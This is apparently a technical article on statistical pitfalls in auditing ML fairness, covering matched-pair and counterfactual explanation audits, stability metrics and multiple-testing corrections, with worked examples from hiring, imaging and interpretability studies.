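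The p-value for the hiring model's 4-point gap fell with the number of pairs in the same way. When there is no real difference, adding data does not tend to raise or lower p, which is why the fair models' scores stayed stable. The table shows the effect at the sizes Wang and colleagues tried. It uses a simpler test than MMD, one that compares the average attribution for one feature in two independent samples, with the measured difference fixed at 0.2 or 0.5 standard deviations.

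| People per group | p for a difference of 0.2 | p for a difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |
| 200 | 0.046 | below 0.0001 |
| 500 | 0.002 | below 0.0001 |

With 10 people per group, even the larger difference gets a score of 0.26 and the verdict "fair". The smaller difference passes with 100 people per group and fails with 200. The score therefore depends on both how much the model's reasoning differs between the groups and how many people the auditor looked at.

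This matters more because the score is also supposed to measure the degree of fairness, not only whether a difference was detected. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, a follow-up paper by the same group, describes a model as fairer the closer its score is to 1. Some evidence supports this. When Wang and colleagues raised the weight on the protected attribute in logistic regression models in 50 small steps, the score fell progressively. So the score can rank models audited on the same number of pairs, but it can't rank a model audited on 50 pairs against one audited on 500.

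It is also unclear how well the choice of 100 pairs applies to subtler bias. In the pair-count study, a neural network qualified as unfair only if its SHAP values for the protected attribute pushed decisions in opposite directions for the two groups. A method that compares SHAP values should find such models easily, and they all scored 0.012 or less at 100 pairs.

Computing time doesn't always justify stopping at 100 pairs. For the logistic regression models, SHAP took 85 seconds per audit on average, while two gradient-based methods took about a quarter of a second. An auditor with access to the model's gradients could use thousands of pairs.

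### When the nearest neighbour is not very near

On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the supposedly fair model scored only 0.525. Wang and colleagues attributed this to poor matches, because they had drawn all 100 pairs from a test set of 200 people. When they searched all 1,000 records instead, the average distance within a pair fell from 2.77 to 2.33 and the score rose to 0.708. These matches were still rough, since a distance of 2.33 spread evenly over the model's 15 features would mean that the members of a pair differed by about 0.6 standard deviations on each.

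They found the same pattern on a Dutch census dataset, where they could vary the number of available records freely. As the pool grew, the pairs became closer and the fair model's score rose, levelling off at about 1,200 records. They recommend searching at least 1,000 records, though the number needed will depend on the number of features.

Bad matches can make a fair model look unfair when the mismatches run in one direction. Random mismatches in both directions would largely even out between the two sets. But if the men in a dataset earn more than the women, loosely matched men will still earn more than the women they are paired with. A model that treats income identically for everyone will then give income higher attributions for the men, and MMD will show a difference between the groups.

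Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, derive this for integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a reference case to the actual one. If that sensitivity is roughly constant, then for two matched people

$$\text{difference in attribution} \approx \text{difference in the feature} \times \text{the model's sensitivity to it}$$

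The formula holds only if both people have the same reference case. In one example, one applicant earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and the other earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. The attributions for income are proportional to 10 and 7 when each applicant is compared with their own group's average, but to 10 and 12 when both are compared with the first group's average. With separate references, the applicant who earns more appears to get less credit for income, although the model treats both alike.

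Popoola and Sheppard match people only on features that should matter for credit, require both members of a pair to have the same true outcome, and let the auditor set a maximum distance beyond which pairs are rejected. This limit makes the matches closer, but it removes people with no close counterpart in the other group, so the audit's conclusion no longer applies to them.

For small datasets, Wang and colleagues suggest generating artificial matches. They estimate the distribution of features in the other group, generate between 100 and 2,000 artificial records from it, and use the closest as matches. On the German Credit dataset, this gave more accurate assessments than matching real people, and generating more candidates helped only slightly. They still prefer real records when there are enough of them, because the quality of artificial ones depends on how well the estimated distribution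 fits the data.

The number of pairs determines the power of the test but not the quality of the matches, which depends on how many records are available for matching. Wang and colleagues' published algorithm doesn't remove anyone from the pool after a match, so the hundredth pair is as close, on average, as the first. Ten pairs from the 200 German Credit records would therefore have matched just as badly as 100 did. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as too few records for 100 similar pairs, which wrongly suggests that fewer pairs would have matched better.

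If an auditor uses each person only once, the early pairs use up the close matches and later pairs are less similar. Adding pairs then increases the test's power but worsens the matches. Whether or not people are reused, adding pairs can't remove an income difference between the matched men and women. It only makes the test more likely to detect that difference, which is then reported as unfair reasoning.

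### Why fair models score close to 1

The German Credit score looks low because the fair models on the other eight datasets had unusually high scores, between 0.943 and 1.000. When there is no true difference, a correctly calibrated p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it should average 0.5. The chance that ten independent p-values would average 0.943 or more is about one in a billion.

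This follows from shuffling matched people as if they were independent, though Wang and colleagues don't discuss it. If the model is fair and the matches are perfect, both members of every pair have identical explanations, so the two sets are identical and the distance between them is zero. A shuffle can put both members of a pair in the same set, which makes the sets differ and raises the distance. Every shuffle therefore gives a distance at least as large as the real one, and p is exactly 1. In less extreme cases, matching still makes the two sets more alike than two random samples would be, so p is well above 0.5.

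A score near 1 is thus partly a sign of close matching. The synthetic dataset fits this account, since its fair model uses only two features, close matches are easy to find, and the score is 1.000. German Credit has 15 features and few records, so its pairs behave more like independent samples. Its score of 0.525 is close to what a calibrated test would give a fair model. (The agreement may be a coincidence, because lopsided matches could also have pulled the score down from a higher value.)

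The test is therefore conservative. It raises false alarms less often than the stated 5%, but it also misses real differences. Suppose an audit uses 100 pairs, the attributions of pair members have a correlation of 0.9, and the groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations. A comparison of averages that treats the groups as independent gives z = 1.41 and p = 0.16, so the model would pass. A comparison that accounts for the pairing gives z = 4.47 and p below 0.00001, so the model would fail.

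On COMPAS, a set of records of criminal defendants, Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary model's positive prediction rates differed by 24 percentage points between African-American and other defendants. Its explanations scored 0.619, and they concluded from this that its reasoning was relatively unbiased. But the fair model on the same data scored 1.000, so 0.619 is some evidence of a difference, even though it is far above 0.05. An ordinary model of law students' results scored 0.422, and its fair counterpart scored 0.990. The ordinary models also had more features, which makes close matches harder to find, so bias may not account for the whole difference in scores.

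The remedy is to shuffle the group labels within each pair. The auditor swaps the two labels or leaves them alone with equal probability, then recomputes the distance once this has been done for every pair. Each pair's members therefore stay in opposite groups, as in the real data. If the matching has left no systematic differences between the groups, a fair model's p-value will again average about 0.5, and small biases will be easier to find. McNemar's test uses the same idea. But the test also becomes more sensitive to differences left by poor matching, so an auditor should first check that the matched groups have similar average incomes, ages and other characteristics.

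Reused neighbours cause an error in the opposite direction. In the published algorithm, the same person can be the nearest neighbour of several others. If each person appears five times, a set of 50 neighbours contains only ten different people, but the shuffle treats it as 50 independent observations. It therefore underestimates how much the sets would vary by chance, which makes false alarms more likely. A pool of 1,000 people has less reuse than a pool of 200, which could be another reason the German Credit score rose. An auditor can limit the problem by reporting how often each person appears and by swapping together all pairs that share a person.

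### Ten runs and up to 36 features

Wang and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds and reported average scores. An average of p-values isn't a p-value, and comparing it with 0.05 can mislead. If nine runs gave 0.04 and one gave 0.90, the average would be 0.126 and the model would pass, although it had failed the fairness test in nine of the ten runs. The individual values and the number of runs at or below 0.05 would be more informative, particularly on German Credit, where the scores varied widely.

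When a model fails, Wang and colleagues look for the responsible features by running the same test on each feature's attributions separately, at the 0.05 level and without correcting for the number of tests. Their largest feature set has 36. With calibrated tests and no true differences, 36 features would produce 1.8 false findings per audit on average. A false finding has a cost here, because one of their remedies is to delete the flagged features and retrain the model. (Accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points on average when they did so.)

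In practice, the number of false findings seems to have been much lower. On a dataset of credit card clients with 23 features, the method flagged sex in all ten runs and no other feature in any of them. If the other 22 features made no difference between the groups, tests with a true 5% false-positive rate should have produced about 11 false flags over the ten runs. The absence of any is further evidence that the shuffling makes the test conservative.

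Other datasets gave less consistent results. On Adult, a set of US census records, the method flagged sex and relationship in every run, but weekly working hours and race in only some. Relationship is an obvious proxy for sex because its values include "husband" and "wife". Wang and colleagues attribute such variation to real differences between trained models. Chance could also produce it, particularly for features whose true difference is close to the smallest that 100 pairs can detect. Within-pair swapping would bring the error rate per feature back up to 5%, so an auditor who adopts it would need a formal correction for the number of features.

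### Changing only the protected attribute

Counterfactual pairs avoid the matching problem. In *Explanation Difference*, Germino, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compute each record's attributions twice, once for each of the protected attribute's two values, with everything else held fixed. They average the absolute difference in each feature's attribution over all records, then add up these averages. The total, which they call EDiff, is 0 when changing a person's recorded sex or race leaves every attribution unchanged.

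EDiff measures the size of a difference, so audits of 50 and 5,000 records estimate the same quantity, but the larger audit does so more precisely. This makes EDiff a better score than a p-value. In one trial on law school data, with sex as the protected attribute, the best model had an EDiff of 0.03 and the worst 0.43, though both gave men and women positive predictions at almost equal rates. An EDiff of 0.43 is clearly worse than one of 0.03, but Germino and colleagues don't say at what value a difference becomes unacceptable.

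As with absolute gaps, differences in opposite directions don't cancel in EDiff. Random error in the explanations therefore raises it, and so does a feature that favours women in half the pairs and men in the other half. Swapping labels within pairs can't provide a p-value for EDiff, because an absolute difference stays the same after a swap. Swapping can test the signed average for each feature, and an auditor could report that average alongside EDiff.

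Popoola and Sheppard object to flipping the attribute in this way. Changing an applicant's race while keeping the same postcode can produce a combination that hardly exists in a segregated city, and a model's behaviour on such a case may reveal little about how it treats real people. Flipping also cannot reveal bias that works through the postcode, since the postcode doesn't change. Matched pairs can reveal some of it, but only if the auditor doesn't match on postcode.

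The two approaches can rank the same models very differently. Germino and colleagues compared nine training methods on nine datasets, ranking them on both EDiff and Wang and colleagues' matched-pair score. The method trained only to minimise EDiff had the best average rank on EDiff, 2.49, and the second-worst on the matched-pair score, 6.53. The model may have stopped using the protected attribute and relied on proxies, or its explanations may have differed only slightly but in a consistent direction, which gives a small EDiff and a low p-value. Germino and colleagues don't test either possibility. Whatever the reason, a company could pass or fail an audit of explanations depending on which measure the auditor picked.

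### Comparing how stable the explanations are

A different kind of explanation audit compares how reliable each group's explanations are. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, add small random changes to a person's data, replace some features with a standard value and measure how much the explanation changes. They convert the result into a stability score, which equals 1 if the explanation stays the same. The GESD metric is the absolute difference between two groups' average scores. They don't match the groups, so a gap could arise because one group contains more unusual cases, whose explanations may be less stable regardless of group.

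One study averaged the attributions from SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the system's behaviour near one case. To see whether the choice of explainer mattered, the study tested for group differences in stability on a dataset about reoffending, using a logistic regression with reweighted training data and a neural network tuned for accuracy, fairness and stable explanations together.

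| Explainer | p, logistic regression | p, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Both, averaged | 0.27 | 0.002 |

For the neural network, an auditor using SHAP alone would report no significant difference, while one using the average would report a highly significant one. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that combining explainers exposes disparities that a single explainer can miss. But combining can also hide disparities. For the logistic regression, the difference is significant with LIME but not with the average. These differences are also small, which can't be seen from the p-values. The neural network's GESD on this dataset was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

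Wang and colleagues reported much better agreement between explainers, with correlations close to 1 between scores from SHAP and two gradient-based methods. But they used logistic regression models with standardised features, where all three methods come close to multiplying each feature's value by its weight. Close agreement is therefore expected, and it may not extend to neural networks.

All these audits also assume that the attributions describe the model's reasoning. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that explanations computed from outside a finished model can never certify that its reasoning is fair. They cite research in which both SHAP and LIME gave misleading explanations of discriminatory models. Adding more pairs can't fix this, because the same explainer is used for every pair.

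### Small groups at the intersections

Stability scores become much noisier when an auditor divides people by several attributes at once. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, extend their measure to groups such as Black women and deal with the noise by shrinkage, which pulls the estimate for a small group towards the overall average:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{n}{n+\lambda} \times \text{group's score} + \frac{\lambda}{n+\lambda} \times \text{overall average}$$

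Here n is the number of people in the group who share the same true outcome, and λ sets how strongly the group's score is pulled toward the overall average. Suppose a group's score is 0.65, the overall average is 0.73 and λ = 20. With n = 10, the adjusted score is 0.70, and most of the gap disappears. With n = 200, the adjusted score is 0.66, and most of the gap remains.

On the reoffending data, the smallest of four groups formed by race and gender had an unadjusted score of 0.65, while the others scored between 0.72 and 0.75. Popoola and Sheppard interpret this gap in two incompatible ways. When they explain why shrinkage is useful, they attribute the low score to the group's small size. In their discussion, they present it as a disparity that MESD detects and ordinary fairness measures cannot.

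The disparity could be real or due to chance, and an auditor can't use shrinkage to tell which, because it reduces both kinds by the same amount. MESD then gives extra weight to comparisons involving the least stable groups, to emphasise the worst cases. The result therefore depends on how strongly the auditor first shrinks small groups' scores and on the size of the random changes. On the Adult data, increasing the noise from 0.01 to 0.5 raised MESD from about 0.001 to 0.006, a larger difference than that among the five training methods, which ranged from 0.0006 to 0.0043. For the group that scored 0.65, an auditor would do better to publish the number of people and a confidence interval alongside the adjusted score, and to collect more records before deciding whether its explanations really are less stable.

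## How many tests produce false findings, and how do the standard corrections work?

An auditor runs 20 independent tests on a system that treats every group alike, each at the 0.05 level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The chance of at least one false finding is therefore

$$1-(1-0.05)^{20}\approx 0.64$$

It is 40% with 10 tests, 84% with 36 (the largest number of features that Wang and colleagues tested) and over 99% with 100.

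The tests in an audit are rarely independent, because auditors reuse the same applicants and job postings. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) explains that this dependence can raise or lower the chance of at least one false finding. With 20 tests, that chance would be 5% if all of them always gave the same answer, and 100% if no two could be wrong together. Tests that share applicants are usually wrong together, so in most audits the chance is probably between 5% and 64%, the figure for 20 independent tests.

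### Two error rates

A correction applies to a family of tests, the set across which the auditor wants to limit errors. (Which tests belong in one family is often disputed.) The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all findings reported. If V is the number of false findings and R the number of findings reported, then

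$$\text{family-wise error rate} = P(V \geq 1), \qquad \text{false discovery rate} = E\left(\frac{V}{R}\right)$$

where V/R counts as zero if the auditor reports nothing.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the false discovery rate because they considered the family-wise rate too strict for many purposes. The family-wise rate treats an audit with one false finding among 50 as a failure, just like an audit whose only finding is false. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that the false discovery rate is never higher than the family-wise rate. The two are equal when no real differences exist, because every finding is then false. An auditor who holds either rate at 5% therefore has at most a 5% chance of reporting any difference in a completely fair system.

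The family-wise rate suits conclusions that a single false finding would overturn. For example, an auditor might rely on one finding to conclude that a hiring model disadvantages at least one of ten groups, or that only one of several models beats the current system.

The false discovery rate suits screening. An auditor who tests 36 features to decide which ones engineers should examine can tolerate a few false leads, and would lose more by missing real ones. Benjamini and Hochberg also recommend it when many findings together support an overall conclusion, because a small share of errors won't change that conclusion. But the rate is an average over the whole list of findings, so controlling it at 5% doesn't give each finding a 95% chance of being true. The findings with the largest p-values are usually the least secure.

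### Ten p-values and four corrections

Suppose an audit produces ten p-values: 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012, 0.019, 0.029, 0.041, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.78. Without a correction, the auditor reports the seven that are at or below 0.05. Four standard corrections replace 0.05 with these cutoffs:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
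| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
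| **Findings** | **7 uncorrected** | **2** | **3** | **6** | **1** |

With the **Bonferroni correction**, the auditor divides α by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/10 = 0.005, and reports every p-value at or below that. Only 0.001 and 0.004 qualify. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the ten separate chances, and 10 × 0.005 = 0.05. The bound holds regardless of how the tests depend on each other.

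These corrections reduce power. If an audit has enough pairs for 80% power on a single test, its power for the same gap falls to 50% when the auditor corrects for ten tests. Correcting for the 240 tests of decisions in Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage study would lower it to 18%.

**Holm.** Sture Holm published an improvement in 1979 that gives the same guarantee, again without assumptions about dependence. The auditor starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the cutoff after each success:

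1. Compare 0.001 with 0.05/10 = 0.005. It passes.
2. Nine tests remain, so compare 0.004 with 0.05/9 = 0.0056. It passes.
3. Compare 0.006 with 0.05/8 = 0.0063. It passes.
4. Compare 0.012 with 0.05/7 = 0.0071. It fails, so stop and report three findings.

Relaxing the cutoff still keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. If seven of the ten null hypotheses are true, the auditor can report at most the three real differences before making a first mistake, so the cutoff is then at most 0.05/7. The chance that any of the seven true null hypotheses produces a p-value that small is at most 7 × 0.05/7 = 5%. The same reasoning works for any number of true null hypotheses. Since Holm's method keeps every Bonferroni finding, an auditor has little reason to prefer plain Bonferroni, apart from its simplicity.

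**Benjamini–Hochberg.** This method controls the false discovery rate. The cutoff for the p-value at rank i among m tests is i × 0.05/m, and the auditor starts from the largest p-value:

1. Compare 0.78 with 0.050, 0.45 with 0.045 and 0.20 with 0.040. All fail.
2. Compare 0.041 with 0.035. It fails.
3. Compare 0.029 with 0.030. It passes, so stop and report this result and all five smaller ones.

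A p-value above its own cutoff still counts as a finding if a larger p-value meets its cutoff. If the fifth p-value had been 0.027 instead of 0.019, it would have exceeded its cutoff of 0.025, but the auditor would still report it because the sixth meets its cutoff.

Benjamini and Hochberg explain the cutoffs by comparing the expected number of false findings with the number of findings reported. Ten tests at a level of 0.029 would produce at most 0.29 false findings on average. The auditor reports six findings at that level, and 0.29/6 is 4.8%, just within the 5% limit. Raising the level to 0.041 would add a seventh finding but allow up to 0.41 false findings on average, and 0.41/7 is 5.9%, which is above the limit.

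A procedure can have a low false discovery rate and still have a high family-wise error rate. For example, an audit might run 20 independent tests, ten where the gap is so large that the p-value is practically zero and ten where there is no gap. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at the 5% level then has a false discovery rate of 2.5%. But the ten real findings raise the cutoff for the next p-value to 11 × 0.05/20 = 0.0275, and in about 24% of such audits at least one of the ten true null hypotheses has a p-value below that. Those audits usually report one false finding among 11.

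The choice of error rate can determine whether an important result counts as statistically significant. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed 15 comparisons from a trial of two treatments for heart attacks. The trial's researchers had reported lower mortality with one treatment, with p = 0.0095 and no correction. This result is not significant under Bonferroni, which has a cutoff of 0.0033, but it is significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, which has a cutoff of 0.0133 for the fourth-smallest p-value. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) gives an example with a larger difference, from a disputed study of children's exposure to low levels of lead. Across all 35 outcomes, a family-wise correction related to Holm's leaves two significant findings, and Benjamini–Hochberg leaves nine.

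**Benjamini–Yekutieli.** The original proof of the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires the tests of true null hypotheses to be independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the guarantee also holds under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, this means that a larger test statistic for a true null hypothesis never makes large statistics in the other tests less likely. One-sided comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with the same white applicants usually meet this condition, because an unusual sample of white applicants shifts all three results in the same direction.

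For any other kind of dependence, the auditor divides the cutoffs by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. With ten tests that sum is 2.93, so the cutoff at rank i becomes i × 0.0017. The auditor again starts from the largest p-value. Every p-value down to 0.006 (cutoff 0.0051) and 0.004 (cutoff 0.0034) fails, and only the smallest, 0.001, passes its cutoff of 0.0017.

Holm's method also works under any dependence between tests, and here it gives three findings with the stronger family-wise guarantee, so Benjamini–Yekutieli is a poor choice for this list. Benjamini–Yekutieli becomes useful when an audit has many findings, because its cutoffs rise with rank and exceed Bonferroni's once the rank exceeds the divisor. With 960 tests, the divisor is about 7.4, so its cutoffs are looser than Bonferroni's from the eighth rank on.

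### How safe is Benjamini–Hochberg in an audit?

Fairness auditors usually look for gaps in either direction, so they use two-sided tests, which don't generally satisfy the positive-dependence condition. Benjamini and Yekutieli left this case open. Many statisticians came to believe that the method still controlled the false discovery rate for two-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, whatever the correlations between them. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) disproves this with a counterexample.

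Under Gaussian dependence, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure's false discovery rate can exceed the level the auditor sets, but the known excess is small at ordinary levels. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the rate is just above 1.04% at a set level of 1%. According to *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026), the rate at level q is at most of order q log(1/q), regardless of the number of tests or their correlations. An auditor can therefore make the true rate as low as desired by choosing a smaller q, which doesn't have to shrink further as the number of tests grows. Benjamini-Hochberg seems a reasonable choice for most audits, though an auditor who needs a strict guarantee under unknown dependence should use Holm or Benjamini-Yekutieli.

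### Using the overlap between tests

Bonferroni's cutoff allows for the worst case, in which false findings never coincide. For 20 independent tests at α = 0.05, the cutoff is 0.0025, only slightly stricter than the exact value of 0.00256. When tests overlap heavily, it is much stricter than necessary. For example, 20 copies of the same test need no correction, but Bonferroni still divides α by 20.

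Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described a solution in a 1993 book. Their method measures the overlap from the audit's own data. For counterfactual pairs, it works like this:

1. Compute a test statistic for every comparison, such as the size of z.
2. Swap the group labels within a random half or so of the pairs. Use the same swaps for every measure, so that measures that usually move together still do.
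3. Recompute all the statistics and record only the largest.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The corrected p-value for a comparison is the share of shuffles whose largest statistic was at least as large as the one actually observed.

A finding therefore must exceed the most extreme result that chance produces anywhere in the family, which controls the family-wise error rate. In a stepwise version, similar to Holm's method, the auditor removes the strongest comparison once it passes and takes the maximum over the rest. The method assumes that group labels are interchangeable when there is no gap, and that a real gap in one comparison does not change how the others vary by chance.

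The more the tests overlap, the fewer separate chances there are for an extreme result, so the largest statistic in each shuffle tends to be smaller. For 20 equally correlated tests with normally distributed statistics, an auditor would need these p-values:

| Correlation between tests | Cutoff from the maximum statistic | Bonferroni cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0026 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.0036 | 0.0025 |
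| 0.9 | 0.013 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The gain is modest until the correlation is high. The method also can't be applied to a list of p-values alone, so it can't be used on the ten in the example. Benjamini and Yekutieli report an experiment that compared six groups of mice with one control group and gave p-values of 0.002, 0.003, 0.012, 0.028, 0.101 and 0.183. Westfall and Young's stepwise method gave three findings and Benjamini–Hochberg gave four. Holm's method would also have given three, since 0.012 is just below its cutoff of 0.0125.

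The maximum statistic also requires fewer shuffles. A permutation test with B shuffles can't produce a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so an auditor who applies Bonferroni to 960 permutation tests needs at least 19,199 shuffles before any result can pass. With the maximum statistic, the corrected p-value only has to be at or below 0.05, so a few thousand shuffles are enough.

### A hiring study with 960 tests

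In *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), Seshadri, Chen and colleagues tested whether language models summarise a résumé differently when the applicant's apparent race or gender changes. They added first names typical of white men, Black men, white women or Black women to otherwise identical résumés, sometimes with matching extracurricular activities. Models summarised the résumés, and software scored each summary on five measures, including reading time and positive or negative sentiment. For each measure, the researchers used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference between the two versions was zero.

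The number of tests grew quickly. Six models, five measures, four demographic comparisons, two summary lengths, two points of view and two settings for the randomness of the output make

$$6 \times 5 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 960$$

Seshadri and colleagues used the share of significant tests as their unfairness score. Without a correction, a model that treated everyone alike would score about 5%. They therefore applied Benjamini–Hochberg separately to each model's race comparisons and its gender comparisons, giving 12 families of 80 tests. After correction, the worst scores were 20% for race and 3% for gender. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B averaged 16.76% for race.

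They repeated the analysis with Bonferroni but show the results only in a chart, without percentages in the text. The Bonferroni cutoff for 80 tests is 0.000625. Mixtral's race score of 16.76% corresponds to about 13 findings out of 80 tests, for which the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff is about 0.008, or 13 times higher. Every Bonferroni finding is also a Benjamini–Hochberg finding, so under Bonferroni Mixtral's race score can only fall or stay the same, and gender scores of zero stay at zero. Bonferroni could therefore shrink the contrast between race and gender, but couldn't reverse it for a model with no gender findings.

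The tests in each family also use the same résumés, and a model that writes longer 100-word summaries for one group may well do the same at 200 words. So the maximum-statistic method would probably have found more differences than Bonferroni while still controlling the family-wise error rate.

The share of significant tests rises with the number of résumés as well as with the size of the differences, so no correction can turn it into a measure of how large the differences are. Seshadri and colleagues saw this in another part of the study, where they tested whether the four groups appeared equally often among the top-ranked résumés. Combining the job postings for each occupation raised the average share of significant results from 3.66% to 30.68%, which they attribute mainly to the metric's sensitivity. They are less careful when they describe the worst case for summaries as 20% of candidates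 "being depicted in less preferable ways", because the 20% is a share of tests, and the tests count differences in either direction.

### An audit where correction changed little

In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) audited four models that rate image quality. Developers use these models to filter training data and to choose the best of several generated images. Xu lightened or darkened the skin in real and synthetic faces by fixed amounts, changed the width of synthetic bodies, and measured how the scores changed. Three sets of images, four models and three measures gave 36 main tests.

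Of the 36 tests, 22 were significant before correction and 20 after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The correction removed so few because most of the effects were strong, and many strong results raise the cutoff for the weaker ones. The cutoff for the 22nd-smallest p-value was about 0.031, compared with 0.0014 under Bonferroni. One of the two results that lost significance had a p-value of 0.036. In a separate family of 24 tests, the number of significant results fell from 15 to 14.

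The correction mattered more when Xu divided the 210 real faces into seven racial and ethnic groups of 30. Of eight tests for differences between groups, four had p-values at or below 0.05, and two of those, both for the scorer HPSv2, remained significant after the correction.

Seven groups also make 21 possible pairs, and an auditor could pick out the pair with the largest difference. For the scorer LAION-Aesthetics, this pair was East Asian and Indian faces, with p = 0.014. Bonferroni would multiply this by 21, giving 0.29. Xu instead shuffled the group labels many times and recorded the spread between the highest and lowest group each time, which follows the same principle as Westfall and Young's method and gave p = 0.155. (Xu's text gives 0.422, which the table of results lists for a different measure.) With 30 faces per group, the test could have missed a real difference, but a p-value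 of 0.014 for the largest of 21 differences is weak evidence that one exists.

### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration of uncorrected testing is a brain-imaging study. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, for a difference in signal between the photographs and rest.

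Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant at p < 0.001, where chance alone would produce about eight. Several of the 16 formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false findings tend to occur in clusters. When Bennett and colleagues controlled either the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate, no voxel was significant, even when they raised the limit from 5% to 25%.

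Many researchers at the time used a strict cutoff such as 0.001 instead of a correction. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues object that the same cutoff can't suit both a scan of 15,000 voxels and one of 45,000, and that readers can't tell how many of the findings to expect by chance. They checked 260 brain-scan studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 and found that 74% used a proper correction. At one conference poster session, only nine of 42 researchers used one. They also mention researchers who decided which comparisons to correct depending on the results.

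Correcting for multiple tests doesn't stop researchers from overestimating the effects they select. Bennett and colleagues warn that estimates of voxel response will be too high if they come from the same data used to choose the voxels for their strong response. The same happens when an auditor tests 36 features and reports the size of the largest gap. Measuring that gap again on a fresh set of pairs would give a better estimate.

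### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to research that tries to explain how neural networks work. In place of the salmon, it uses a randomly initialised network, which is untrained and has random numbers as its weights. Such a network hasn't learned anything, so any explanation of what it has learned must be false. The paper reviews earlier research in which several popular methods produced plausible explanations of random networks. For example, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a decision, can look just as sensible after researchers randomise the weights.

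The paper's demonstration uses BERT, a language model from Google, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through it and tested many summaries of its internal activity for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at 0.05. The researchers deliberately applied no correction, and they expect that Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg would remove these weak correlations. The salmon study showed this same problem with uncorrected tests.

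Correction can't fix the other part. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a review's sentiment from the network's internal activity. Probes did better than chance even on random networks. This effect is real, and more data would confirm it. Random layers scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, so a probe can still learn that some words tend to appear in negative reviews. The null hypothesis that the probe does no better than chance is false, but rejecting it doesn't show what the network learned in training.

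A better null hypothesis is that the trained network is no easier to read than a random one. The researchers trained the same probes on 100 random versions of BERT and calculated

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks whose probe did at least as well}}{100 + 1}$$

In predicting sentiment on 1,000 review sentences, every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. For grammatical categories such as noun and verb, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the random networks. In another model, probes for the location of places performed clearly better on the last trained layers than on random ones, so some results pass the stricter comparison. The sentiment effect could also be real, since the advantage over random networks grew in the later layers.

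An auditor who corrects for multiple tests may also need more random networks. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.0042 (0.05 / 12), so no layer could reach significance with fewer than 239 random networks.

Neither remedy addresses one reason that some explanations fail. The paper gives the example of a network with two internal parts that each copy the input, either of which is enough to produce the output. A researcher who switches off the first part will conclude that the second explains the behaviour, and a colleague who switches off the second will conclude that the first does. Both explanations fit the observed output perfectly, so the researchers have to intervene on each part separately to tell that both matter.

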